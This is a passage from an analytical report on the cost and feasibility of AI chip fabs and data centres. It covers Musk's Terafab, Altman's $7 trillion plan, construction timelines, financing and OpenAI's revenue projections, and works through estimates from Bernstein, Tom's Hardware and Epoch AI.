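2. Convert racks into chips. The 600-kilowatt rack that Nvidia presented in 2025 holds 576 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of an AI system's calculations. Filling 1.7 million of them takes about 960 million GPUs.
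3. Convert chips into wafers. Each GPU measures about 825 square millimetres, so a standard wafer, 30 centimetres across, has room for roughly 62. Some always come out faulty. Bernstein's figure of 22.4 million GPU wafers fits these numbers if about 43 chips on each wafer work. Bernstein added 2.716 million wafers for central processors (CPUs), which coordinate the GPUs, and 15.824 million for high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data.
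4. Divide the wafers by what one fab can process in a year. Bernstein assumed 50,000 wafer starts per month, or 600,000 a year.
5. Multiply the number of fabs by the price of one, which Bernstein put at $35 billion.

Bernstein concluded that Terafab would need 142 to 358 fabs and about $5 trillion. The $5 trillion matches the low end of that range, 142 fabs at $35 billion each. But the published inputs give only 68 fabs, which would cost $2.4 trillion, when all 40.9 million wafers are divided by 600,000 per fab. Bernstein must have allowed for something else that Tom's Hardware does not list, perhaps idle time or older, less efficient racks.

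### Which assumptions drive the gap

Tom's Hardware used Bernstein's wafer estimates but made different assumptions about the fabs. One phase of a modern fab for logic chips, which do the calculating, typically starts about 20,000 wafers a month, or 240,000 a year. Dividing the 25.116 million GPU and CPU wafers by that annual figure gives about 105 fabs, which would cost $3.15 trillion at $30 billion each. Memory fabs are cheaper and much larger. The table applies both sets of assumptions to the same number of wafers.

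| | Bernstein's fab | Tom's Hardware's fabs |
|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers per fab per year | 600,000 | 240,000 |
| Logic fabs needed | 42 | 105 |
| Price of a logic fab | $35 billion | $30 billion |
| Cost of all logic fabs | $1.5 trillion | $3.15 trillion |
| Memory wafers per fab per year | 600,000 | 1.8 million |
| Memory fabs needed | 26 | 9 |
| Price of a memory fab | $35 billion | $20 billion |
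| Cost of all memory fabs | $0.9 trillion | $0.2 trillion |

The price of a fab matters less here than the price of its capacity. Bernstein's assumptions imply about $58,000 per logic wafer of annual capacity, and those of Tom's Hardware imply $125,000. Bernstein's assumptions therefore lower the total for logic, where most of the money goes, and raise it for memory, although Tom's Hardware writes that they raise the total.

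To allow for Terafab's inexperience, Tom's Hardware then assumes that only 80% of its chips work and calculates that it needs 126 logic fabs costing $3.78 trillion. Dividing 105 fabs by 0.8 gives 131 fabs, which would cost $3.9 trillion. But Bernstein's wafer count already includes faulty chips, so the adjustment probably counts some of them twice. Including memory and chip-packaging plants, Tom's Hardware puts the total at "well north of $4 trillion". These estimates are only precise enough to put the cost at several trillion dollars.

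TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, shipped 15 million wafers in 2025, its best year, including millions made with old technology. Terafab's logic wafers alone would exceed that total by two-thirds, and all of them would use leading-edge technology. TSMC has between 35 and 50 fab modules for wafers of this size, which it built over several decades.

Musk's goal is easier to reach because it is measured by the electricity the chips draw, not by how much they calculate. A chip that draws twice the power needs half as many wafers per terawatt, so using chips that run hotter than Nvidia's would reduce the number of wafers needed.

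Terafab has informally told equipment makers of a smaller, nearer target of 1 million wafers a month after 2032, about 700,000 of them for memory and over 300,000 for logic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk’s Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032*. At Bernstein's ratio, 3.6 million logic wafers a year would supply about 140 gigawatts, a seventh of the larger goal. Meeting the full wafer target would take about 15 logic fabs and five memory fabs, or $550 billion before packaging, at the fab sizes and prices Tom's Hardware used. The highest sum in Terafab's planning documents, $119 billion, would buy perhaps 40 gigawatts a year if all of it were spent on logic, which would still make Terafab a large chip company.

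### Altman's $7 trillion, worked backwards

Altman's 2024 plan named a sum, $7 trillion, but no number of fabs was published, so analysts estimated the number from the sum. Quartz reported in February 2024 that Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein estimated the money would buy more than 200 leading-edge fabs at $30 billion each. At that price, $7 trillion would buy 233 fabs. If each started 20,000 wafers a month, together they could process about 56 million wafers a year, nearly four times TSMC's 2025 output.

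This division leaves out nearly all other costs and supply limits. Willy Shih, a Harvard Business School professor who previously worked at IBM, told Quartz that even 100 fabs would require new steel mills and concrete plants, and that obtaining enough lithography machines could take decades. Data centres for the chips, power stations to run them, a stronger grid, and the wages and materials needed to operate the fabs would all cost extra.

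The New York Times later reported that Altman had told TSMC the $7 trillion would cover 36 fabs plus data centres. At $30 billion each, 36 fabs cost about $1.1 trillion, so more than four-fifths of the money would have gone elsewhere. Rasgon's 200 fabs and Altman's reported 36 could both be right, because nobody had published what the total covered. According to the newspaper, TSMC's executives thought even 36 fabs absurd and took to calling Altman a "podcasting bro". A contract chipmaker has to keep every new fab full for years to recover its cost, and it bears the loss if a customer's forecast turns out wrong.

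Asked in Dubai how many GPUs $7 trillion would buy, Nvidia's Jensen Huang answered, "Apparently all the GPUs." His serious objection, which Quartz also reported, was that computers keep getting faster, so the world needs fewer of them than a simple projection suggests. According to Business Insider, he valued the world's existing data centres at about $1 trillion and expected that to reach $2 trillion within four or five years.

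Huang's forecast now looks too low. The four largest hyperscalers alone expect to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, which is most of the increase he expected over the whole period, though some of that money will go to things other than data centres. Chips did get faster, but customers still wanted more of them. Faster chips would not help Terafab reach its goal, which is measured in watts. Huang's objection was a better argument against spending $7 trillion than against large spending in general.

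### Machines, yield and people

Some inputs to a chip factory take a long time to get, no matter how much the buyer pays. The scarcest are lithography machines, which use light to project circuit patterns onto the wafer. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines print the less demanding layers.

Tom's Hardware assumes that one leading-edge logic fab needs 100 lithography machines, counting both EUV and DUV, so Terafab's 126 logic fabs would need 12,600. ASML shipped 48 EUV machines and 131 of the most advanced DUV type in 2025, a total of 179. At that rate, equipping the fabs would take about 70 years. This somewhat overstates the wait, because the 100 may include simpler machines that the 179 leaves out, and ASML is expanding. But ASML would have to increase its output many times over to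 make the terawatt reachable in the 2030s.

The nearer target looks manageable. The Information reported that Terafab is considering buying up to 100 EUV machines by 2030 at roughly $400 million each, according to the Russian news report *Илон Маск может купить 100 передовых литографов ASML для своего мегазавода Terafab* (2026). That is about two years of ASML's EUV output at the 2025 rate. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in July that the company's expansion plans for 2027 and 2028 already allow for Terafab, according to *ASML уже подстраивает свои мощности под Terafab* (2026). He also said that ASML had nearly sold out its EUV capacity for 2027, so Terafab is competing with TSMC, Samsung and Intel for machines. Buying 100 machines would cost about $40 billion, more than twice the $16.8 billion that SpaceX has announced for the first phase.

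Yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, depends on experience. In a common simple model,

**Y = e^(−A × D)**

where A is the chip's area in square centimetres and D is the average number of defects per square centimetre. Take a fab with one defect per ten square centimetres. About 90% of its chips work if each measures one square centimetre, but only 44% if each is as large as Bernstein's GPU. Halving the defects raises the second figure to 66%. At 44%, Terafab would need about 60% more GPU wafers than Bernstein estimated, and correspondingly more fabs. Chipmakers soften this by switching off the faulty parts of a chip and selling the rest. They lower D over years of production, and a new company starts with none.

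Tom's Hardware points out that the new contract chipmakers of recent decades grew out of established manufacturers, had government backing or kept to niche products. Intel's contract business and Japan's state-backed Rapidus have yet to prove themselves at the leading edge. Terafab, unlike them, has its own customers, but it still needs engineers. Tesla has been recruiting them in Taiwan, according to Mint's *Elon Musk says TSMC could join Terafab*. Even TSMC complained of too few skilled workers in Arizona, and its first fab there opened late as a result.

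### How long recent fabs took

Companies with decades of experience have built chip factories in the United States since 2020, and their own announcements can be used to compare the plans with the outcomes.

| Site | Announced | Planned start | Actual or revised start | Cost at announcement, and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Arizona | May 2020 | 2024 | Late 2024, after a warning in 2023 that it would be 2025 | $12 billion; $65 billion for three fabs by 2024 |
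| Samsung, Taylor, Texas | November 2021 | Second half of 2024 | 2026, as revised in 2024 | $17 billion; over $37 billion for a larger project |
| Intel, Ohio | January 2022 | 2025 | 2030 or 2031, as revised in February 2025 | $20 billion; about $28 billion |
| Texas Instruments, Sherman, Texas | November 2021 | 2025 | December 2025 | About $30 billion for four fabs |

The costs in the table rose partly because the companies enlarged the projects, so the increases are not all overruns. TSMC has since committed $265 billion to Arizona, according to Mint. Some delays also had causes other than construction. Intel slowed its Ohio site to match demand and save cash, and Samsung had trouble finding customers for Taylor. Terafab should have less trouble finding customers, as long as Musk's companies buy its chips.

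Texas Instruments is the encouraging case. Bach reported in *Texas Instruments opens first semiconductor factory at massive Sherman site* that the company broke ground in 2022 and opened the factory on schedule. But it makes older and simpler types of chip, and has run fabs for decades. It also left itself room to adjust. A second building is largely in place and can start up when there is enough demand, while the third and fourth depend on economic conditions.

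Even the successful projects took about four years from announcement to production. Musk's target of late 2028 gives Terafab about two and a half years, and he said the date had "big error bars", according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite*.

### What Terafab has funded and begun

One of Terafab's two sites, a research fab next to Tesla's factory near Austin, has been under construction since April 2026. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects the building to take about 15 months and the equipment another six, so the first wafers could slip into 2028, according to DonanımHaber's *Elon Musk’ın dev çip fabrikası için kritik geri sayım başladı*. The first EUV machine should arrive in mid-2027 and may have to wait for the building. Musk nevertheless wants a working test chip from this site by May or June 2027, according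 to IT之家's *马斯克半导体工厂 Terafab 规划曝光，存储芯片产能直接对标三星*. That target is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's schedule. The team plans to make and test about ten chip designs a year there.

The production site is in Grimes County, Texas. The $16.8 billion first phase is expected to create 3,000 jobs, and the finished campus is to have 100 million square feet of floor space, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County* (2026). Musk's first price, in March, was for the whole project, but Electrek (2026) noted that the new figure covered only an "initial phase" and that the rest was left vague. SpaceX can afford this phase. Its *Form 10-Q* (2026) shows $51.3 billion of cash at the end of September, about three times the phase's cost, although its rockets, satellites and data centres draw on the same money. That cash would cover less than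 half of $119 billion, and about 1% of Bernstein's $5 trillion.

SpaceX is not obliged to go further. The *Project Description* in its application for a state tax programme sets out up to four phases, each able to make chips on its own. After completing one phase, the company will decide whether to build the next. In the terms used above, the later phases are options that SpaceX holds.

Progress on the site is less clear than the announcements suggest. Dodge's data date the start of construction to October, and DonanımHaber reported excavation for the foundations. Yet in early December the county was still reviewing permits, which its officials described as a step towards breaking ground, according to KXXV's *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County as construction permits advance*. SpaceX had just applied to set up a concrete plant. Its permits cover construction from 1 December 2026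 to the end of 2028, which is after the date by which Musk wants chips in volume.

A fab can begin production in one part while builders finish another, so production could in principle start before construction ends. DonanımHaber gives industry estimates of 20 months for the building and 17 for installing equipment. If the work starts in October 2026 and the two stages run one after the other, it would end in November 2029. Overlapping them would bring that date forward, but the same article mentions volume production only in the 2030s. A small first production line by late 2028 looks possible, but anything larger by then looks improbable.

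### Intel's part

Intel joined the Terafab project in April 2026 and is to supply 14A, a manufacturing process with many hundreds of steps. Neither side has published terms. According to Tom's Hardware's *Musk rejects rumors of TSMC takeover of Terafab*, Intel is generally understood to be licensing the process, but outsiders don't know whether it will also help to get production running. Intel plans to start volume production with 14A only in 2028, so Terafab's staff would be learning a process that Intel had barely used.

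The agreement is also loose. In its S-1, SpaceX warned that "neither Tesla nor Intel are obligated to remain a part of the project" (quoted by Tom's Hardware). Electrek (2026) summarised the filing's account of the Tesla partnership as a "general framework" with no binding terms. By July, Intel had mentioned Terafab to American regulators in a single line of an earnings release, according to *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors).

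In October Musk confirmed that he had also talked to TSMC, which raised the prospect of a more experienced company running the fab. He then ruled that out, writing on X, "No, we will build and run the fab," as quoted in CNA's *Musk says TSMC won't run Terafab AI chip complex*, though he said TSMC might sublease part of it. Tom's Hardware thinks a sublease would be hard to arrange because a building equipped for Intel's process would need different machines and materials for TSMC's, and Intel would want strict barriers between its trade secrets and a competitor's engineers.

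Musk's companies have other sources of chips besides Terafab. TSMC and Samsung are due to make Tesla's next processor, the AI5, and Tesla has a $16.5 billion agreement with Samsung for the processor after that. If Terafab runs late, Intel could make Tesla's chips in its own fabs, according to the Russian report on the ASML order.

### The case its backers make

Tesla justifies Terafab by saying that it and SpaceX "will require more chips than current & future global production can supply", as quoted in Financial Express' *SpaceX is building world’ largest semiconductor plant in US*. The chips would go into Tesla's robots and self-driving taxis and into data centres that SpaceX hopes to put in orbit. None of these uses needs anything close to a terawatt yet, and the companies have given no date by which they will.

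The evidence for a shortage today is better. Taiwanese media reported that AI5 might arrive late because Tesla's production partner was giving its limited TSMC capacity to more profitable orders from Microsoft and Google. Musk had already cut the chip's memory from 144 to 96 gigabytes because supply was short. A company facing such shortages has an ordinary commercial reason to want its own fab, even one a hundredth of Terafab's advertised size.

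Chipmakers normally design, print, package and test chips at different sites. Terafab would do all of this in one building, along with making the masks that carry the circuit patterns. Its backers also hope this will cut the time to develop a new processor to a few weeks, down from six to nine months. SpaceX benefited from a similar approach of fast repetition when developing rockets. Putting the stages together removes the transport and queues between them, but each wafer still has to go through a long series of steps, and nobody has shown that a leading-edge logic chip can be designed and finished in weeks.

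Equipment makers have begun to take Terafab seriously. *머스크 반도체 공장 '테라팹' 본격 시동...日 장비업체에 발주 타진*, a Korean article by 오 relaying the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, reports that many doubted in March that Musk had the expertise or even the intention to build fabs, but that the continuing shortage has since made Terafab a plausible large customer. The article also cites an industry forecast that chip sales will reach $1.5 trillion in 2026, up 90% in a year. The $3.15 trillion for Terafab's logic fabs is about two years of sales at that level. When Altman sought trillions, $7 trillion equalled about 13 years of the industry's sales. Terafab's sum is therefore less absurd than it would have been in 2024, though still far beyond what one group of companies could raise.

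SpaceX has been more cautious with its own investors, telling them that it expects to keep buying "a significant portion" of its computing hardware from other suppliers and that Terafab might not meet its aims on time "or at all".

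## Whether the data centres can be built and paid for

Chips bring in no revenue until someone installs them in a building with enough electricity and cooling. Whether data centres can be built is easier to judge than whether Terafab can, because companies have already finished many data centres and outsiders can count them in satellite images. Whether companies can pay for them is harder to judge, because most of the money buys chips that may be out of date within a few years.

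### What one gigawatt costs

Bernstein estimated in November 2025 that a one-gigawatt site full of Nvidia's Blackwell chips costs about $35 billion, according to Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). By June 2026 it expected a site with the next generation of chips, Vera Rubin, to cost about $47 billion, the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn reported in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?* (2026). Jensen Huang, then at Nvidia, put the price at $50 billion in October, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia GTC Berlin Keynote*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives $38 billion, and Exame's *Chips, refrigeração e energia* (2026) cites a Bloomberg scenario of about $30 billion for a site near Abilene.

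| Estimate | Chips, servers and networks | Land, buildings, power and cooling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein, Blackwell, November 2025 | About $20 billion | About $15 billion | $35 billion |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | $26 billion | $12 billion | $38 billion |
| Bernstein, Vera Rubin, June 2026 | $32.3 billion | $15 billion | $47.3 billion |
| Bloomberg, Abilene scenario, October 2026 | $17.1 billion | About $13 billion | About $30 billion |
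| Huang, October 2026 | No split given | No split given | $50 billion |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI's $38 billion is the cost per gigawatt of power for the computers alone. Per gigawatt for the whole site, its figure falls to about $30 billion, because cooling and other equipment use some of the power, leaving less for servers. Bernstein counts power for the whole site, so its June estimate is more than 50% higher than Epoch AI's comparable figure. Epoch AI also applies one price per watt to every generation of hardware, while Bernstein priced the newest. Bernstein also expects the price of high-bandwidth memory to triple by 2027. At the June 2026 price, the same site would cost about $2.7 billion less.

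Bernstein's Blackwell estimate has the most detailed breakdown. GPUs account for 39% of the cost and networking for 13%. Mechanical and electrical equipment accounts for close to a third, including about 6% for generators and turbines, 5% for transformers and 4% for cooling. That leaves roughly $3 billion for the land and building. Nvidia's gross profit on the chips is about 29% of the total, or $10 billion.

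### Waiting for electricity

Power equipment is a small part of a data centre's cost, but it often determines when the site can open. A developer that wants grid power applies to the local utility, which studies whether its lines can carry a load as large as a city's and builds any missing lines and substations. Regulators decide who pays for them. Each substation needs transformers to lower the transmission line's voltage to a level the site can use. A developer that generates its own power usually needs gas turbines, which come from a few manufacturers such as GE Vernova and Siemens Energy.

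Data centres have opened late because of waits for turbines, grid connections, local approval and water-cooling equipment, according to The Information, and GE Vernova has used the turbine shortage to raise its prices. Land prices also reflect the scarcity of ready grid connections. The property consultancy Cushman & Wakefield found that sites with power available in the main American markets were rising in value by 51% a year in 2026, Exame reported.

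Some developers avoid the queue by generating their own power. At least three of the seven Stargate sites will use on-site gas plants, which Epoch AI expects to save time and raise costs. The 620 gas engines that Texas permitted for Shackelford County average about 4 megawatts each, so the operator can start some before the rest arrive. Sites with their own power plants almost always connect to the grid eventually, so their owners also pay for a substation.

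### How long construction takes

Walid Saad, an engineering professor at Virginia Tech, told CNBC that a one-gigawatt data centre could take three to ten years, Tangermann reports in *OpenAI's Obsession With Data Centers Is Running Into Trouble*. The sites Epoch AI tracked appear to have been much faster, taking from just over a year to about 3.6 years between the start of construction and operation, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026).

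The two ranges start from different points. Saad was talking about regulations and permits, which take time before building begins. Epoch AI counts from when satellite images or local permits show that land clearing has begun. A company that announces a site before it has permits or power can expect a timeline closer to Saad's range, while one that buys a site with both can build in about two years.

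### Announced and delivered capacity

Epoch AI estimates how much of a site is running from public evidence, in four steps:

1. Its researchers find the site through news reports, permits or satellite images.
2. They count the cooling units outside the buildings and estimate, from the size and number of the fans, how much heat each unit can remove.
3. They convert that heat into the power the computers can draw, then multiply by about 1.2 to 1.4 to get the power for the whole site.
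4. They check the result against permits, which often list the backup generators, and against company statements.

About 80% of Epoch AI's estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. At Abilene, six separate sources gave between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147. Telling when a building has started running is harder. On 23 April 2026 Epoch AI halved its estimate of the capacity running at Abilene, which had been 0.6 gigawatts, after a post by Oracle implied a lower figure. Other trackers sometimes disagree with Epoch AI. Epoch AI expected Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, to be the first to reach a gigawatt, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth, according to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*.

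The table gives Epoch AI's findings for the Stargate sites in April.

| Site | Planned for the whole site | State in April 2026 | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | 0.3 GW running | End of 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2 GW | Roofing the first building | End of 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | Foundations | End of 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Frame and roof of the first building | End of 2028 |
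| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Foundations | End of 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Foundations | End of 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Some cleared land | Unknown |

Abilene has since kept to its schedule. In late November Epoch AI estimated its capacity at 824 megawatts for the computers, or roughly 1.15 gigawatts for the whole site. Its computing power was about what Epoch AI had projected for the finished campus. That makes it the third-largest known AI data centre, behind New Carlisle and SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, but it accounts for only about an eighth of the capacity planned at the seven sites. The others must go from foundations to full operation in under three years. Epoch AI has observed construction times in that range, but several crews will be competing for the same equipment.

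The same gap appears worldwide. Cushman & Wakefield valued all data-centre projects at about $2.3 trillion, and builders had started on $492 billion of that, about a fifth. The 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks can together draw 20.4 gigawatts, and it estimates that they hold 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. Because the count is incomplete, it can show whether a particular site has capacity, but not that a company lacks it.

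### Sites that OpenAI gave up

OpenAI dropped an expansion at Abilene that would have taken the site to 2.1 gigawatts. Microsoft took the adjacent 900 megawatts with the same developer, Crusoe. As in Norway, the capacity went to another tenant after OpenAI withdrew.

OpenAI can leave a site fairly easily because it builds little itself. Tangermann, citing CNBC's sources, reports that it still owned no data centres outright in March 2026. Established companies change their plans too. Microsoft paused construction on the second phase of its Fairwater campus in Wisconsin in January 2025, according to Epoch AI's reading of satellite images.

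Energy costs were one of OpenAI's reasons for pausing its British project. Whether they alone could justify the pause depends on their share of a site's annual costs.

### The yearly cost of one gigawatt

Suppose a company borrows the price of a data centre and repays it in equal yearly instalments. Each instalment is

**A = C × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)**

where C is the sum borrowed, r the yearly interest rate and n the number of years. The lender must receive payments worth C in today's money, and a payment that arrives after k years is worth A/(1 + r)^k today. Adding these up for all n years gives C = A × (1 − (1 + r)^−n)/r, and solving for A gives the formula.

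The example below uses Bernstein's prices for a Vera Rubin site. The interest rates come from debt issued to finance computing capacity for Anthropic, which Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes. Investors charged 8.5% on the part of the chip debt that no supplier supports, and 7.75% on buildings at one site, Lake Mariner. The electricity price of 8.34 cents a kilowatt-hour and the average load of 71% come from a cost model by Epoch AI. The 20-year period for the buildings matches the length of OpenAI's leases in Ohio.

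| Part | Sum or quantity | Terms | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networks | $32.3 billion | 5 years at 8.5% | $8.2 billion |
| Land, buildings, power and cooling equipment | $15 billion | 20 years at 7.75% | $1.5 billion |
| Electricity | 6.2 million megawatt-hours | $83.40 per megawatt-hour | $0.5 billion |
| Total | | | $10.2 billion |

In the first year, $2.7 billion of the payment on the chips is interest and $5.5 billion repays the loan. The annual total leaves out staff, maintenance and taxes. Electricity is about 5% of that total, so tripling its price would add only $1 billion a year. Energy costs therefore seem a weak reason to pause a whole project, unless the expected profit was already thin or the power was hard to obtain at any price.

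Idle time costs more, because the two loans cost about $0.8 billion a month whether or not the site is running. Huang said equipment takes four to five months after it arrives to produce anything to sell, which at these rates costs about $3.6 billion. He said a new Nvidia system would cut the delay to about one month, though customers cannot get it until early 2027.

Interest rates matter less than they might seem to. The supported part of Anthropic's chip debt pays 5.75%, which would lower the yearly cost of the chips from $8.2 billion to $7.6 billion. At 15%, close to the yield on CoreWeave's bonds in October 2026, it would be $9.6 billion. How long the chips last makes a larger difference:

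| Chip life | Yearly cost of the chips | Yearly cost of the site |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $12.6 billion | $14.7 billion |
| 5 years | $8.2 billion | $10.2 billion |
| 7 years | $6.3 billion | $8.3 billion |

Epoch AI's model, which assumes older, cheaper servers and a hyperscaler as owner, gives an annual cost of $8.5 billion in its main case. The cost is about $13 billion a year if the equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

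OpenAI's contract with Oracle gives a rough market price of about $13 billion a year per gigawatt, which would cover the costs in the example if the chips last five years but not if they last three. Huang expects a gigawatt to produce much more revenue, about $40 billion a year. OpenAI's reported 2025 revenue of $13 billion, on about 1.9 gigawatts, works out to about $7 billion per gigawatt. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Huang, because he was describing newer chips and OpenAI uses much of its capacity for research and free users. However, Huang also had a commercial interest in the estimate, since he was selling the chips.

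### How long the chips last

Companies write off the price of a chip over its expected life, and Bernstein gives four to six years as the usual range for servers and networks. The period they choose changes reported profit but not the cash spent. Writing off $32.3 billion of equipment over three years instead of six raises the annual expense from $5.4 billion to $10.8 billion.

BGR's *How Much Does It Cost To Build A Data Center?* makes the popular argument that chips have a short life because they wear out when they run all day, and because each new generation forces owners to replace the old one within a couple of years to keep up. Progress in hardware gives this some support. A Vera Rubin rack can do 3.5 times as many calculations per second as a Blackwell rack. It draws more power, but Bernstein's figures imply about twice as much computing per gigawatt.

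Yet an old chip can still be worth something after a newer one comes out. Once the owner has bought it, running it makes sense as long as it earns more than its electricity and upkeep cost. Since electricity is such a small part of the yearly cost, a chip could lose most of its rental value and still be worth running.

When the site has no spare power, an old rack occupies space that a new one could use. In the example, replacing every rack would cost $8.2 billion a year, so the owner should do it only if the new racks would bring in at least that much more than the old ones. If demand is high enough for that, owners will replace chips early but can afford to. In a slump, owners would keep the old chips running for years, at rents that might not repay the loans. Falling rents are therefore a greater danger to lenders than chips wearing out.

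Lenders have so far planned for about five years. Anthropic leases its Google-designed chips for that long, and its lease payments are supposed to repay the debt, with the racks as security. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive. Colossus 1, an early site of this type, opened in August 2024, so nobody has yet seen how such a site earns money in its fifth or sixth year.

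### Who will lend

Epoch AI argues that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI computing, citing Anthropic as an example. Anthropic announced $50 billion of American infrastructure in November 2025, when its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was under $9 billion. Investors have since committed nearly $50 billion of debt.

Special-purpose vehicles, separate companies that each own one project and borrow against it, took on the debt. One of them is borrowing up to $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of chips and lease them to Anthropic. Others have borrowed $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of data centres at five sites. That is $10.6 billion a gigawatt, close to Epoch AI's estimate of $12 billion for construction.

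Most of this money depended on guarantees from stronger companies. Broadcom, which supplies the chip systems, would cover losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stopped paying, and Google would cover part of the rent on the buildings. Investors took $4.5 billion of the chip debt without Broadcom's support, at a rate of 8.5% instead of 5.75%. Epoch AI warns that this gap overstates the value of Broadcom's promise, because the supported investors also get their money back first.

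In May 2026 The Information took the opposite view, that capital has become the main bottleneck, when introducing a panel of executives from three smaller cloud companies. It put the cost of the 156 gigawatts that the consultancy McKinsey projects for 2030 at close to $7 trillion. Both views can be right, because access to capital depends on the borrower. Anthropic could use Google's and Broadcom's credit, while CoreWeave faces yields near 15%. Even the hyperscalers have less room to fund construction themselves than before. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports a June 2026 projection that capital expenditure at Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that they would have to borrow, sell assets or spend their savings to keep building.

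### OpenAI's projections

Stan reported that a presentation OpenAI prepared in July 2026 projected revenue of about $36 billion for 2026 and $350 billion for 2030. Over those five years, OpenAI expected to spend $278 billion more than it took in (negative free cash flow), down from $305 billion in its May projection. The projected shortfall fell even though planned spending on computing had risen since February to $856 billion. Stan attributes the drop to the share of the construction that partners finance, but OpenAI still has to pay those partners for the capacity later.

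Revenue would have to grow about 77% a year to get from $36 billion to $350 billion. The table shows revenue, in billions of dollars, at that rate and at 50% a year.

| Growth per year | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 36 | 64 | 112 | 198 | 350 | 760 |
| 50% | 36 | 54 | 81 | 122 | 182 | 475 |

Even on the faster path, the five years of computing cost more than all of OpenAI's revenue, almost half of which arrives in 2030. If growth were 50% and spending stayed the same, OpenAI would need another $285 billion, doubling its projected cash burn. It could cut some spending, but take-or-pay contracts limit how fast. OpenAI also aims to have 30 gigawatts by 2030. At the example's $10.2 billion a gigawatt, running all 30 for a year would cost about $306 billion, leaving little of the $350 billion for anything else.

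The first step of the plan looks achievable. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that its annualised revenue was about $50 billion by the end of November. If OpenAI earns at that rate for the whole fourth quarter, its revenue for the second half of the year will be about $22.5 billion. It would then need only $13.5 billion from the first half, and its annualised revenue had already passed $25 billion in February.

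Revenue in 2027 is less certain. According to the same Wall Street Journal report, relayed in Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), OpenAI's annualised revenue had barely changed in two months. OpenAI says it is "rapidly growing". If revenue stayed at the November rate throughout 2027, it would total $50 billion, $14 billion less than on the faster path. Two months are too few to establish a trend, but the adjusted operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, more than that quarter's revenue, so a long pause in growth would soon force OpenAI to raise more money or buy less computing.

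### How strong the demand is

The usual answer to such doubts is to point to Nvidia's latest results. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, 103% more than a year earlier. Sales to hyperscalers rose 71%, and sales to other cloud companies, industry and businesses rose 195%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Nvidia's Colette Kress said that demand still exceeded supply. The company raised its growth forecast for the next financial year from about 70% to 75%, and its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months.

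These figures show that companies want to build data centres, but not that the data centres will pay for themselves. Nvidia's sales are its customers' spending, so they would be just as high if those customers were building too much. Daniel Newman, who runs the research firm Futurum Group, told CNBC in March 2026 that investors want OpenAI's revenue to grow fast enough to justify what it spends. Its revenue has risen since then.

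Revenue from AI users is better evidence. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026. In April its servers could not keep up with demand, and paying customers ran into usage limits and outages, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). A developer that is short of capacity has a strong reason to sign for more.

But Axios also described a weakness in the business, which is that an AI developer has to spend more on computing as it wins more customers. Its servers can be fully used and still bring in less than they cost each year. Developers also have to order capacity before they know how many customers they will have. If they order too little, customers leave for a competitor, and if they order too much, they keep paying for servers nobody needs.

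## What companies must disclose to investors

Investors in an AI developer bear the risk that it orders capacity it never needs, so they need to know how much it has committed to buy and how binding those commitments are. US securities law, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces, requires companies that sell shares or bonds to the public to publish material information, meaning facts that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. It makes companies liable for misleading statements but does not limit what they may spend. Anyone can read the documents for free, and most of what outsiders know about the terms of AI commitments comes from them.

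### Yearly and quarterly reports

A listed American company files an annual report, Form 10-K, with accounts that an outside auditor has checked, and three shorter quarterly reports, Form 10-Q. The balance sheet in these reports lists what the company owns and owes on a single day. Most AI commitments are missing from it, because a company normally records a debt for goods or services only after the supplier delivers them. Readers find the commitments in the notes to the accounts, under headings such as these:

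- **Purchase obligations** are binding orders for things the supplier has not yet delivered, such as chips or cloud capacity.
- **Leases not yet begun** are signed leases on buildings or machines that the tenant cannot use yet. They move onto the balance sheet when the landlord hands over the asset.
- **Guarantees** appear in the notes at the most the company might have to pay, while the balance sheet carries only an estimate of what the promise is worth, which is usually far less.

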